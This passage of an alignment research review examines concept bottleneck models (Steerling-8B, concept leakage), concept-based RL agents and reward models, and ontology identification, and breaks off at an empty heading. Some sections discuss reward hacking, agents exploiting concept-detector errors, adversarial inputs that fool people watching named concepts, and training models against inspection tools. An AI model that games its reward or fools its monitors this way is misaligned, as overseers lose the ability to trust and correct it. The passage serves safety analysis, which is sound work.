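Most of the detailed results in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) concern the easier task of classification. The method turns a trained language model into a CBM. ChatGPT lists concepts that go with each class, which gave 208 concepts for a set of film reviews and 476 for a set of encyclopedia entries. Asking a language model about every concept in each of the 560,000 encyclopedia training entries would take more than 266 million requests, so the researchers use a small embedding model to score how similar each text is to each concept phrase.

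They then correct the scores by setting a concept's score to zero whenever ChatGPT listed that concept under a class other than the text's true class. A new layer learns to reproduce the corrected scores, and a linear label predictor computes the class from that layer's output.

| Model | Film reviews | Business reviews | News | Encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, uncorrected scores | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
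| Bottleneck, corrected scores | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuned model | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |

The correction removes most of the accuracy gap, but it also puts the class into the concept labels. Suppose "good acting" is on the list for positive reviews, and half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones praise the acting. The true concept c then carries no information about the class y. After the correction, a negative review that praises the acting scores zero, so the corrected label c̃ is above zero only for positive reviews. For someone who already knows c, the corrected label settles the class in the half of cases where c is true:

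I(y; c̃ | c) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½ bit

The "good acting" unit learns to imitate c̃, so training rewards it for detecting positive reviews as well as praise for acting. The higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the concepts became more accurate. The bird classifier with a fixed table of GPT-4's descriptions had the same fault.

Sun and colleagues also asked people to judge the units, partly by showing them the texts that activated each one most. Their model's average rating was 1.5 times that of earlier methods. This test would probably miss the leakage in the example, since positive reviews that praise the acting look like valid examples of "good acting".

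The same researchers built a version that generates text. They report that it performs as well as ordinary models, and that a chatbot made this way can detect toxic requests and let users control its answers through the named units.

### Making room for what has no name

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 design, concept bottleneck generative models, that adds a side channel to the named concepts. To keep the side channel from duplicating the concepts, a training penalty pushes its vectors to be at right angles to the concept vectors.

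The company Guide Labs applied this idea to large language models. In its first design, which Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, the output layer received only labeled concepts and concepts the model had learned without labels. They reported almost the same accuracy with this bottleneck as without it.

Steerling-8B, which the company released in February 2026, adds a third part, the residual, to hold whatever the two groups of concepts leave out. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the June version of the report by Madsen and colleagues, includes a test of the residual on a model of about 1 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the best of four endings for a passage, the model scored about 36% with the residual and 31% without it. Guessing gives 25%, so removing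 the residual lost the model almost half its advantage over guessing. This loss is larger than the 2025 results would suggest, though the two sets of experiments used different training settings.

### How Steerling-8B scores a token

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It learns by filling in tokens that training has hidden, and it writes in blocks of 64 tokens, several of which it can fill in at once. For each position, it works as follows:

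1. A network of 32 layers turns the text into a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. A small network gives each of 33,732 labelled concepts a value between 0 and 1 and keeps the 32 highest. Each concept has its own learned list of 4,096 numbers. The model multiplies each list by its concept's value and adds up the results to get k̂.
3. Another small network does the same for 101,196 discovered concepts, keeping the 128 highest, to get û.
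4. The model subtracts both sums from the hidden state to get the residual, ε = h − k̂ − û.
5. A linear output layer takes the sum of the three parts and gives every token y in the vocabulary a score, using that token's weights W_y:

score(y) = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

Because the last step only multiplies and adds, a user can see exactly how much each concept contributed to a token's score. However, the two subtractions in step 4 cancel the additions in step 5:

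k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h

In ordinary use, the output layer therefore receives the same hidden state it would receive without any concepts. The concepts describe the hidden state but don't restrict what passes through it. If random numbers replaced the concepts' lists, the sum would still equal the hidden state exactly, because the residual would make up the difference. For the same reason, setting a concept to zero changes the output only if the residual stays at its old value.

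Training still gives the model some incentive to use the concepts. It randomly switches off 10% of the residual, and later 30%, so the model can't depend on it completely. One loss term trains the discovered concepts to reproduce what the labelled ones miss, and another penalises correlation between the labelled part and the unnamed parts. Guide Labs chose correlation because the output layer only adds the parts together. But uncorrelated variables can still determine each other, as Mahinpei and colleagues pointed out, so the unnamed parts may hold information about the labelled concepts in a form the penalty doesn't detect.

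The labelled part also has a large capacity for leakage. There are about 2³⁶⁴ ways to choose 32 concepts from 33,732, so the choice alone can carry up to about 364 bits, before counting the concepts' exact values. Specifying one token from the vocabulary takes less than 17 bits.

### Where the labels come from

Guide Labs found no existing list of concepts broad enough for general text, so it built one with a pipeline called Atlas. A language model, Mistral Small, wrote about 10 to 15 tags for each of 44 million short passages. Atlas grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. This produced about 33,600 topics, such as "infant feeding nutrition". The company added about 80 tones of voice, 38 demographic references and 8 categories related to alignment. It then trained a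 smaller model to assign the labels and ran it on 11 billion passages.

Science accounts for 38% of the concepts, and technology and the social sciences for about 15% each, which reflects the texts in the training data. Most of the labels name a passage's topic rather than a fact about the world. A variable for "fire behavior and resistance" should be high for a safety manual, a novel or a false report about a fire, so an agent with the goal of raising it could succeed by writing about fires.

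The labels are also rough. A language model judged them on passages that the labelling model had not seen in training, and rated their relevance 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 2 means the concept is weakly present and 3 means it is moderately present. The concept names scored better. People who saw only the words typical of a concept's passages rated how well each name fit. Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. This comparison covered 34 concepts and did not test whether Steerling's variables respond to them.

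Each label applies to a whole passage, but the model computes a concept value for every token. Training combines the values k_t into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

P = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − k_n)

If each of 150 tokens had a value of 0.02, P would be 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 0.95. A model can therefore agree closely with the labels while the values for individual tokens vary for other reasons. Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports an AUC of 0.962 for detecting labelled concepts, which does not rule out this variation.

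Guide Labs' main protection against leakage resembles independent training. The company replaces the predicted concept values with the true labels in a share of training steps, which fell from 100% to 50% during the main training run. In a smaller experiment, it let the share fall to zero and had a language model rate how well the words each concept promoted matched the concept's name. The rating stalled at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when the share stopped at 50%, although both versions predicted text equally accurately. Training to predict the next token can evidently make a concept drift from its name, as training to predict the grade did in the jointly trained knee models. In Steerling's short final stage of training, however, the share fell to zero and the rating held at 3.77.

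### Benchmark results

The company compared Steerling-8B with six models of similar size on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

| Model | Training compute, relative to Steerling-8B | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 |
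| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 |

Steerling-8B scores about 6 points below the average of the other six models in the table. Guide Labs calls this competitive given that it used less compute. LLaDA, also a diffusion model, scored 10 points higher than Steerling-8B with about twice the compute. All of these models are well behind current systems. They were also trained on different data, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the concepts.

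The company trained smaller models with and without the concept layer on the same data. Those with the layer performed slightly worse, and the gap did not grow with scale. The largest used about 1/250 of Steerling's compute. Because the concept layer included the residual, the experiment did not test how well a model would perform if it relied on the concepts alone.

All these figures come from the company, and independent evaluations are scarce. Outside writing about the model tends to explain its design. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026), for example, presents Steerling-8B as a diagram and describes it as the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

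### How much of a prediction the concepts account for

According to Guide Labs, concepts account for 87.6% of the size of a token's score and the residual for the remaining 12.4%. The calculation ignores plus and minus signs and combines labelled and discovered concepts:

share = (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

A high share does not mean that concepts decide which token comes next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two leading candidates have these scores:

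| Token | Labelled concepts | Discovered concepts | Residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 9.1 |
| Rome | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 8.1 |

Concepts account for 88% of the score for "Paris", about the same as Steerling's average. But they contribute equally to the score for "Rome", so only the residual determines which scores higher.

Removing the residual is a better test of how much it matters. In the release post, Guide Labs reports that removing it from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. On those tasks, at least, most of the useful information seems to pass through the concepts. Much of that information may pass through the discovered concepts, which outnumber the labelled ones three to one and were not named in advance. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) identified some of these as concepts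 for British spelling, typing errors and broken characters. A model needs such details to predict text, but a list of topics leaves them out. Testing the labelled concepts alone would require removing the discovered ones too.

### Do the labels drive the model's decisions?

*Steerling-8B*, a forum post with the same title as the company's announcement, argues that training the concepts to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if those concepts have no effect on its decisions. The post calls this an example of "the most forbidden technique", a nickname for training a model against the tools people use to inspect it. Such training may change what the tools show without changing how the model works.

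The technical report answers part of this objection. Guide Labs requires each concept to be part of the computation that produces the output, and the concept's stated contribution to predict the effect of editing it. Steerling's last step meets both requirements. If everything else stays fixed, changing a concept's value changes each token's score by exactly the predicted amount.

But the model computes the concept values only after its 32 layers have produced the hidden state. Those layers could determine the answer "Paris" through a process that no concept describes, and the value for "European geography" could then be high because the hidden state already represents Paris. The concept would still contribute to the score, but it would not explain how the model chose the word.

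Guide Labs also distinguishes a concept's effect from the accuracy of its name. In the report's example, a "sports" variable also contains hidden information about gender. The stated contribution correctly predicts the effect of editing the variable, but the name "sports" doesn't cover everything the variable contains. The company counts this as leakage. None of the four interpretability measures it tracks as its models grow directly measures this extra information.

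### Suppressing and amplifying a concept

To suppress a concept, Guide Labs pushes the hidden state away from the concept's direction, then lowers the scores of the tokens that this direction promotes. If a(v) is how strongly the direction promotes token v, and s is the strength of the suppression, the second step is:

new score(v) = score(v) − s × max(0, a(v))

The maximum prevents a side effect of plain subtraction. When the researchers subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, tokens such as "ISBN" and "Publisher" became less likely, but "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely because the concept's direction had been lowering their scores. With the maximum, the scores for "problem" and "breakpoints" don't change.

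The concept's current value doesn't appear in this formula, so the step lowers the same tokens whether or not the concept contributed to the original output. If the model stops writing about publishing, that is evidence that the direction controls publishing words, but not that the concept had caused the model to write about publishing.

To measure amplification in more detail, the company chose 72 concepts at random and used a language model to score how clearly each one appeared in the text and how well the text read, both on a scale from 0 to 2.

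| Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Adding the concept's direction, before extra training | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Adding the concept's direction, after extra training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Adding the direction made the concept more prominent than naming it in the prompt did, but the text read worse. Before the extra training, roughly a third of the concepts failed to activate at any strength, which Guide Labs links to rarer concepts. The company traced the failures to the model's earlier training, which had not included added directions. It then trained the model to raise a concept's value when someone adds its direction, and to favour words typical of that concept. This training makes the model easier to control, but it also makes the later scores weaker evidence about whether the concepts drive the model's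 ordinary output.

Guide Labs has also used concepts to reduce harmful answers. In its *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 80% to 29%, a larger reduction than the company got by training a LLaMA model on 10,000 corrective examples. The method combined suppressing concepts with copying the concept values of the reply "I cannot help with that" onto the model's response to another prompt. Copying can produce a refusal without anyone identifying which concept led to the harmful answer, so the combined figure doesn't show how much suppressing named concepts achieves alone. Guide Labs says it has only begun to test how reliable the approach is.

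## Does a bottleneck keep an agent's goal on the named quantity?

An agent can use named concepts in its policy, its reward or its world model. The policy is the rule for choosing actions, and a bottleneck there limits what the agent can base its actions on. The reward is the number that training teaches the agent to increase, and a bottleneck there limits what is rewarded. The world model predicts the results of actions. If it describes the world in named concepts, designers can write the goal as a statement about a predicted future.

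Researchers have tried all three, mostly in video games and small grid worlds. They usually train the agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Much of this work puts the bottleneck in the policy, but the reward that sets the goal still comes from elsewhere, such as the game's score.

### Pong and the wrong paddle

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents called SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents) and tested them on nine Atari games. A SCoBot starts from a list of the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position and colour. Fixed formulas use this list to compute relations, such as the distance between two objects or an object's speed. The researchers train a small neural network to choose actions from these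 relations, then fit a decision tree that imitates the network and picks the actions in its place. In a skiing game, for example, a person can read from the tree that the agent steers right because the left flag is more than 15 pixels away.

In each game, at least one version of the SCoBot scored about as well as an agent that worked directly from pixels, or better.

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball past the other. The SCoBot won by an average of 17.2 points out of a possible 21. Its tree showed that it mostly compared the height of its own paddle with that of its opponent's and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the game makes the opponent follow the ball with a slight delay. When Delfosse and colleagues sampled positions over 100,000 frames, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent was 0.996, so the opponent's height accounts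 for about 99% of the variation in the ball's height. The opponent's height may even have been the more reliable signal, since the ball flickers on the screen.

The researchers then made the opponent invisible but left it playing. The SCoBot and the agents that worked from pixels all fell to the level of random play. Maps of the pixels most important to the pixel agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible and did not reveal the problem. The SCoBot's tree did reveal it, and the researchers fixed it by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training the agent again. The retrained agent averaged 17.5 points in the ordinary game and could also play when the opponent was hidden.

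The fault lay in the rule that connected concepts to actions. Two named quantities nearly always agreed, and nothing in training favoured the one a person would have chosen. The concept values came from the game's memory, so they were almost perfectly accurate and could not leak information. The reward, the game's own score, was also right. Correct names made the fault easy to find and repair, but they didn't prevent it. The repair required someone to know that a player doesn't need the opponent's position, which would not be true of every game.

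### Rewards written over named quantities

Delfosse and colleagues also used the concepts to write extra rewards. In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from monkeys. Punching monkeys earns more points than climbing, so agents trained on the score tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. The researchers added a reward, which they describe as based on the mother's distance from the joey, and the agent then completed the level in every test.

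Although the reward is described in terms of the joey, the code in the paper's appendix never uses the joey's position. The code rewards the kangaroo for moving up, and for moving left on some floors and right on others. In this level that route leads to the joey, but if the joey were on a lower floor, the same reward would still send the agent to the top.

Delfosse and colleagues mention a similar result from CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When other researchers moved the coin, their agents ignored it and ran to the end. In CoinRun the substitution happened during learning, whereas in Kangaroo the designers wrote it into their formula. A formula over named quantities has the advantage that anyone can read it and notice the substitution.

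In the game Skiing, the player must ski between pairs of flags but gets no credit for this until the end of the run. The researchers added a reward based on the horizontal distance to the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. The formula used the right quantities but left out speed, so they added a reward for skiing downhill faster. With both rewards, the agent averaged −6,530 points, compared with −4,336 for people and −17,098 for random play, covering about 83% of the gap between random and human play. Agents without the extra rewards did worse than random play.

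An extra reward was another way to correct the Pong agent. Random play needs about 2,200 steps to earn a point. A reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball cut this to about 820, and agents trained this way did not depend on the opponent's position.

### Agents that have to learn their concepts

These experiments largely bypassed the concept predictor, the part of a CBM where drift in meaning arises. To imitate an imperfect predictor, Delfosse and colleagues hid each object 5% of the time and randomly shifted positions by a few pixels. A version with a neural network instead of the tree learned about as well with these errors as without them in every game except Kangaroo. But random errors are a weaker test than the errors of a trained network, which makes the same mistake every time it processes the same image. An agent can learn to exploit repeatable mistakes but not random ones.

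Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, replaced the data from game memory with a detector that learned to find objects without labels. The best Pong agent scored 16.8 with the detected objects and 19.0 with the true ones. In Boxing, the scores were 65.0 and 97.0. In Skiing, the detector often classified trees as the player, so a reward based on the distance between player and flag would sometimes have measured the distance between a tree and a flag.

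A neural network chose these agents' actions, and the researchers also extracted if-then rules that imitate the network. With learned objects, the best agents that acted by such rules scored 14.4 in Pong and 51.8 in Boxing. The researchers say the rules were numerous and complex, and that several with conflicting outputs could apply at once. A reader might not have found the Pong agent's fault from such rules.

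Training a detector with labels raises a different difficulty, because an agent meets millions of situations and somebody has to label them. An earlier method, the concept policy model, used between 1 million and 15 million labels per task. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, reduced this to between 300 and 5,000 while keeping nearly the same reward. Their method repeats the following steps:

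1. The current policy acts in the environment and collects images, skipping many of them at random so that the set isn't full of near-duplicates.
2. Several concept predictors judge the images, and a person labels those on which the predictors disagree most.
3. The main concept predictor trains on all the labels collected so far.
4. The concept predictor is frozen, and the policy trains on the game's reward.

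Labeling in several rounds matters because the policy reaches new situations as it improves. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the full method earned 100% of the achievable reward. A version that used all its labels in a single round earned 53%, and its concept errors were about four times as large.

Freezing the predictor also prevents training for reward from making the concept values less accurate. This can happen in the concept policy model, which trains both parts at once, as in joint training of a CBM. Ye and colleagues avoid this problem by freezing the predictor, but a frozen predictor's soft scores can still leak, as in the digit experiment. They report concept errors but not leakage. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, a 2025 dissertation that puts a concept bottleneck inside a world model, leaves open whether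 concepts that depend on each other would leak enough to make the bottleneck pointless.

Ye and colleagues also replaced the human labeller with GPT-4o. Agents then got 83% and 88% of the achievable reward in two grid worlds, but less than 25% in the other three tasks. Current models would probably label better. *CDE* (2025) treats such labels as a noisy training signal instead of passing them directly to the policy.

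Even accurate concepts may not be enough for an agent to act well. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, give an agent's version of the requirement that a concept set be complete. Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards, with each later step's reward multiplied by a further factor γ, slightly below 1. If two situations have the same concept values, the agent must treat them alike. Let ε be the largest difference in Q, for any one action, between two such situations. The reward the agent loses by seeing only the concepts is then at most:

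2ε / (1 − γ)²

If ε is zero, the agent loses nothing. Otherwise the limit grows quickly, and with γ = 0.9 it is 200ε.

In the experiments, how accurate an agent's concept predictors needed to be depended on the task. With predictors that were 95% accurate, agents earned a reward of 93 on a scale from 0 to 100 in a grid world. In the pole-balancing task, they earned 77 with three concepts, but never more than 43 when the predictors were 85% accurate. In Pong and in a simulation of insulin dosing, 95% accuracy was not enough for a nearly optimal reward.

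### Reward models with named parts

Researchers have also used named concepts in the rewards for training language models. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model is trained to get high scores from the reward model. The score is a single number with no stated reasons. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes it hard to notice when a reward model favours something people don't want. For example, language models have learned to write unnecessarily long answers because their reward models scored long answers highly.

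Wang and colleagues trained a reward model called ArmoRM to rate each answer on 19 named objectives, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second network sets the weight of each objective based on the prompt, so safety can count for more when a request is dangerous. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers, compared with 83.6 for a conventional reward model built on the same language model.

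Most of the 19 ratings turned out to be strongly correlated with verbosity, so a high "helpfulness" score was partly a sign of a long answer. The researchers corrected each rating r_i by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity rating:

r_i′ = r_i − λ_i × r_verbose

They chose each λ_i to make the correlation between the corrected rating and verbosity zero on a reference set of answers. This is a sensible correction for judging answers like those in the set. But a language model trained on the corrected ratings would start to write different answers, and the correlation might not stay at zero for those.

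Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, developed this approach into an explicit concept bottleneck. Their model gives each answer a score c on ten concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. The reward is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₀c₁₀

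The weights depend only on the prompt, so an answer can affect its reward only through its ten scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one answer scores 2 points higher than another on helpfulness and 3 points higher on verbosity, and that the weights are 1 and −0.5. Its reward is then higher by 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which the model converts into a 62% chance that people prefer it. A user can see that the extra verbosity cancelled three quarters of the gain from helpfulness.

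The data came from UltraFeedback, a collection of 63,967 prompts with four answers each. GPT-4o judged which of two answers was better on each concept. To limit the number of labels needed, each round added the 320 expected to reduce the model's uncertainty most. The model's concept accuracy rose faster than with randomly chosen labels, but its accuracy in predicting preferences was about the same.

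Laguna and colleagues calculated the preferences in this experiment as a weighted sum of GPT-4o's judgements on the same ten concepts, rather than collecting them from people, so the concept set was complete by construction. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn the ten scores efficiently, but not that ten concepts cover what people want from an answer. With people's real preferences, anything missing from the list would create the usual pressure towards leakage, because the model trains on concepts and preferences together.

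Neither paper reports training a language model on its reward, so their results don't show whether named parts keep a trained model's behaviour closer to what the names describe.

### A goal inside the world model

*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the original idea of writing a goal over named variables. Its agents act in grid worlds, including one where the agent must step on a button to open a door, avoid lava and reach a goal in the next room. A neural network reads an image and gives every concept, such as "the agent is in this square", a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Rules written by the designers then predict how the concepts change with each action.

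The network learns its concepts without direct labels. For each training run, it receives only a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent eventually reached the goal, and it must find readings of the images that fit both these facts and the rules. One rule says that if the agent moves right but stays in the same square, there is a wall to its right. A network can satisfy this rule by never recognising the agent. The researchers prevented this by using the rule to adjust only the readings for walls. With the best training method, the concepts were almost always right, even with 50 training runs.

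To plan, the agent reads the first image, predicts the results of a series of actions and adjusts the actions to make the goal statement as true as possible. When the researchers changed the door so that it opened and closed at every step, they gave the agent the new rule without retraining its network. The agent solved 94.9% of the tests. A world model without named concepts solved 7.2%, but it was not given the new rule, so its task was harder.

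The way a goal statement is scored can create a loophole. Here, the goal was for the agent to eventually reach the goal square. One scoring method combines the degrees of truth at each step with the same formula that Steerling-8B's training uses to combine concept values across a passage. If the degree of truth were only 0.1 at each of 40 steps, the score would be 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 0.99, so the goal would count as almost fully achieved although the agent was never clearly in the square. Another method takes the highest single value, which would be 0.1. The 94.9% figure comes from planning with this second method, while the first solved 84.3%. Andreoni and colleagues attribute the difference to better search among possible actions.

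This design partly protects the goal. The network interprets only the first image, and every later step of the plan comes from the rules, so the agent gains nothing by planning to produce an image that would fool the network. Designers must, however, supply complete and correct rules for an environment in which nothing happens by chance and everything relevant is visible. They can do this for a grid with a door and some lava, but not for a diamond factory.

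### Optimising against a detector

Where the rules aren't known, an agent has to keep consulting its concept predictor, and its reward will depend on what the predictor reports. Such an agent gains from any situation in which the reading is high, whether or not the concept is present. It will prefer a false diamond to a real one whenever:

reading for the false one − cost of the false one > reading for the real one − cost of the real one

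Real diamonds are expensive to make, so the false one can win even with a somewhat lower reading.

High accuracy on test images gives little protection, because the agent can search. Suppose a detector wrongly reports a diamond in one image out of every 10,000 that contain none. Someone who tests it on 1,000 such images has about a 90% chance of seeing no mistakes. An agent that tries 50,000 different situations has a 99% chance of finding at least one. If the mistake is repeatable, the agent can keep returning to it, so an error that was rare in testing can become the agent's usual source of reward.

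Raman, Milani and Fang prove that if an adversary can choose where nearly perfect concept predictors make their few mistakes, it can make the two situations that differ most in value look identical to the agent, even if the predictors are wrong about only one of them. No method of choosing concepts can prevent this, so the average error rate is a poor guide unless the errors fall at random.

In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) tested how easy such mistakes are to find. They searched for changes to an image, too small for a person to notice, that alter the predicted concepts but not the final label. They tried to remove concepts the model had found and to introduce concepts it had not. The table gives introduced concepts as a percentage of the number the model originally found. For knees, removing a concept means shifting its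 value by more than 2.

| Training | Removed, birds | Removed, knees | Introduced, birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 66% | 62% | 33% |
| Sequential | 56% | 54% | 30% |
| Joint, with defence | 32% | 5% | 13% |
| Hybrid, with defence | 23% | 1% | 23% |

Hybrid training fits the concept predictor alone for the first half of training and both parts of the model together for the second. The defence adds altered images, with their correct concept labels, to the training data. It worked very well on the knee models, but attacks on the bird models still often succeeded.

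The attack that introduces a concept matters most for an agent trying to raise a variable. The attack was also harder than the agent's task would be, because it had to keep the final label unchanged. But Sinha and colleagues had direct access to the network and its pixels, as in the earlier search on drawings of shapes. An agent acting through a camera may lack that access, though it might still find a printed picture that has the same effect.

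The agent might not need to change the concepts. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) describes altered images that look the same as the originals and give the same concept predictions but a different final output. If that output were the reward, a person who monitored only the named concepts would see nothing unusual.

Labelled concepts help against some kinds of tampering. *Birds look like cars* (2025) describes a way to manipulate the learned prototypes of a prototype-based network so that people are deceived about how it works. The paper reports that this manipulation can't be used on CBMs, because the concept labels constrain their training more strictly. Hidden triggers planted in a model should also be easier to notice when people can compare the named concepts with the image. Both points concern an outsider who interferes with the model,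 not an agent that looks for inputs the model gets wrong.

The planner in the grid world and the attack on bird photographs both repeatedly calculate which small changes would raise a target value and then make them, though the planner changes actions and the attack changes pixels. If the planner also had to predict future images and pass them through the concept network, it could end up choosing actions whose predicted images fool the network instead of finding a good plan.

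The studies of agents and reward models leave this case untested:

| Study | Place of the concepts | Source of concept values | What the agent tries to increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delfosse and colleagues | policy and added reward | game memory | score plus a formula over named quantities |
| Grandien and colleagues | policy | learned detector | score |
| Ye and colleagues | policy | learned detector | score |
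| Laguna and colleagues | reward | learned detector | no agent trained |
| Andreoni and colleagues | world model and goal | learned detector for the first image, then rules | truth of a statement about concepts |

None of these papers reports training an agent to raise a learned concept detector's readings and then checking whether the concept was present. The argument that such an agent would exploit the detector therefore rests on the attacks, on the behaviour of language models trained with ordinary reward models, and on reasoning about what a search for high readings would find.

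The method of Ye and colleagues may offer a defence. Each round collects labels from the situations the policy now reaches, so if the agent had learned to exploit a false reading, people would see those images and could correct the reading. Training would then reward the agent for finding another mistake. Whether the detector would improve faster than the agent found new errors probably depends on how many labels the budget allows and whether people can recognise a convincing fake.

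Atari games would make this easy to test, because their memory holds the true positions of the objects. Researchers could reward an agent for keeping its paddle level with the ball, as measured by a learned detector, and compare the detector's readings with the memory as training continued. If the measured distance kept shrinking while the true distance did not, the agent would be exploiting the detector's errors instead of following the ball.

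## What becomes of a goal over named concepts when the agent's picture of the world changes?

The agents that planned with goals over named concepts operated in grid worlds whose rules never required a new concept. An agent that keeps learning may come to describe the world in terms its designers never used. The ontology identification problem is how to give such an agent a goal that still refers to the same thing after its description changes.

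Arbital divides the problem into two difficulties. One is unknown representation, where the designers know what a diamond is but can't find it in the agent's model. The other is unknown substrate, where the designers don't know what diamonds are ultimately made of, so their definition may rest on mistaken physics.

A companion tutorial, *Ontology identification*, gives an example of unknown representation. A programmer shows the agent graphite and diamond and notes which parts of its model respond to carbon. The agent then rewrites its model to run more efficiently, and the programmer no longer knows which parts represent carbon. Such changes would probably happen long before the agent discovered any new physics.

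A frozen concept predictor can't use anything the agent learns later, so freezing a CBM's predictor may not avoid this difficulty. Suppose the designers trained it to tell diamonds from glass, and the agent then discovers cubic zirconia, a crystal that looks like diamond but contains no carbon. The agent's world model would distinguish the two crystals, but its goal might still cover both as diamonds. If the predictor keeps learning along with the rest of the model, the meaning of its concepts may drift.

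### An agent that believes only in atoms

Arbital explains unknown substrate with a variant of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, favours simpler programs, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Because there is no general way to find diamonds inside an arbitrary program, the variant, AIXI-atomic, considers only simulated universes made of classical atoms, as physicists might have described them around 1900.

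Every hypothesis has the same format. Each atom has a type number, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The designers can then write the goal directly:

amount of diamond = number of type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four others, all of type 6

This goal needs no concept predictor, so the agent has no detector to fool. The goal still fails once the agent sees evidence of nuclear and quantum physics, because none of its hypotheses contains a nucleus. The simplest explanation available to the agent is that an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to its camera. Under this hypothesis, the diamonds in our world are data in a simulation and contain no type-6 atoms. The agent would therefore try to make more diamonds in the outer universe where it thinks the computer is, and its behavior in our world would be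 hard to predict.

Letting the agent consider quantum universes would not help if its goal stayed the same. The formula would find no type-6 atoms in them and return zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent gives a quantum universe a probability of 0.999999 and the atomic computer 0.000001. If D(a) is the amount of diamond that action a would produce in the outer atomic universe, the expected amount is:

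0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × D(a)

Only D(a) affects which action ranks best, so the agent would act as if the quantum universe did not matter, even though it would be almost certain that it lived in one.

People would expect the agent to conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons, and to adjust its goal. Arbital calls this the utility rebinding problem and offers no formula for solving it. Part of the difficulty is deciding what to value. Carbon-12 has six neutrons and carbon-14 has eight, and a definition written before anyone knew about neutrons doesn't settle whether both count. The choice hardly matters for diamonds, but an agent with a goal about people would face a similar choice on discovering chimpanzees. It could ask its programmers, unless it had also defined "programmer" in terms of classical atoms and could no longer identify them.

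### How far this resembles leakage

In the three-number model, the variable "x is positive" came to carry information about z because the task required z and no named variable represented it. Similarly, AIXI-atomic uses atoms to represent quantum physics because it needs quantum physics to explain its observations and has no terms for it. In both cases, a fixed vocabulary carries content that its designers did not intend. Each term still looks correct, because the x variable rounds to the right answer and each type-6 atom fits the definition of carbon.

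The analogy is loose because AIXI-atomic is an ideal reasoner, not a trained network, and its atoms have no exact scores that could store extra information. It represents quantum physics through the arrangement of a vast number of atoms, which is more like the way random yes-or-no concepts together described an image of a digit.

A concept variable is also a detector, so people can find its mistakes by comparing its value with the object in the image. But AIXI-atomic's atoms are the building blocks of its hypotheses, so they are correct by definition in each hypothesis.

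The remedies also differ. Adding a missing concept usually reduces leakage in a classifier, but AIXI-atomic's vocabulary already lets it predict anything a computer can calculate, because atoms can form a computer. A goal can therefore refer to the wrong thing even when the vocabulary is sufficient for prediction.

### Hypotheses that people can search

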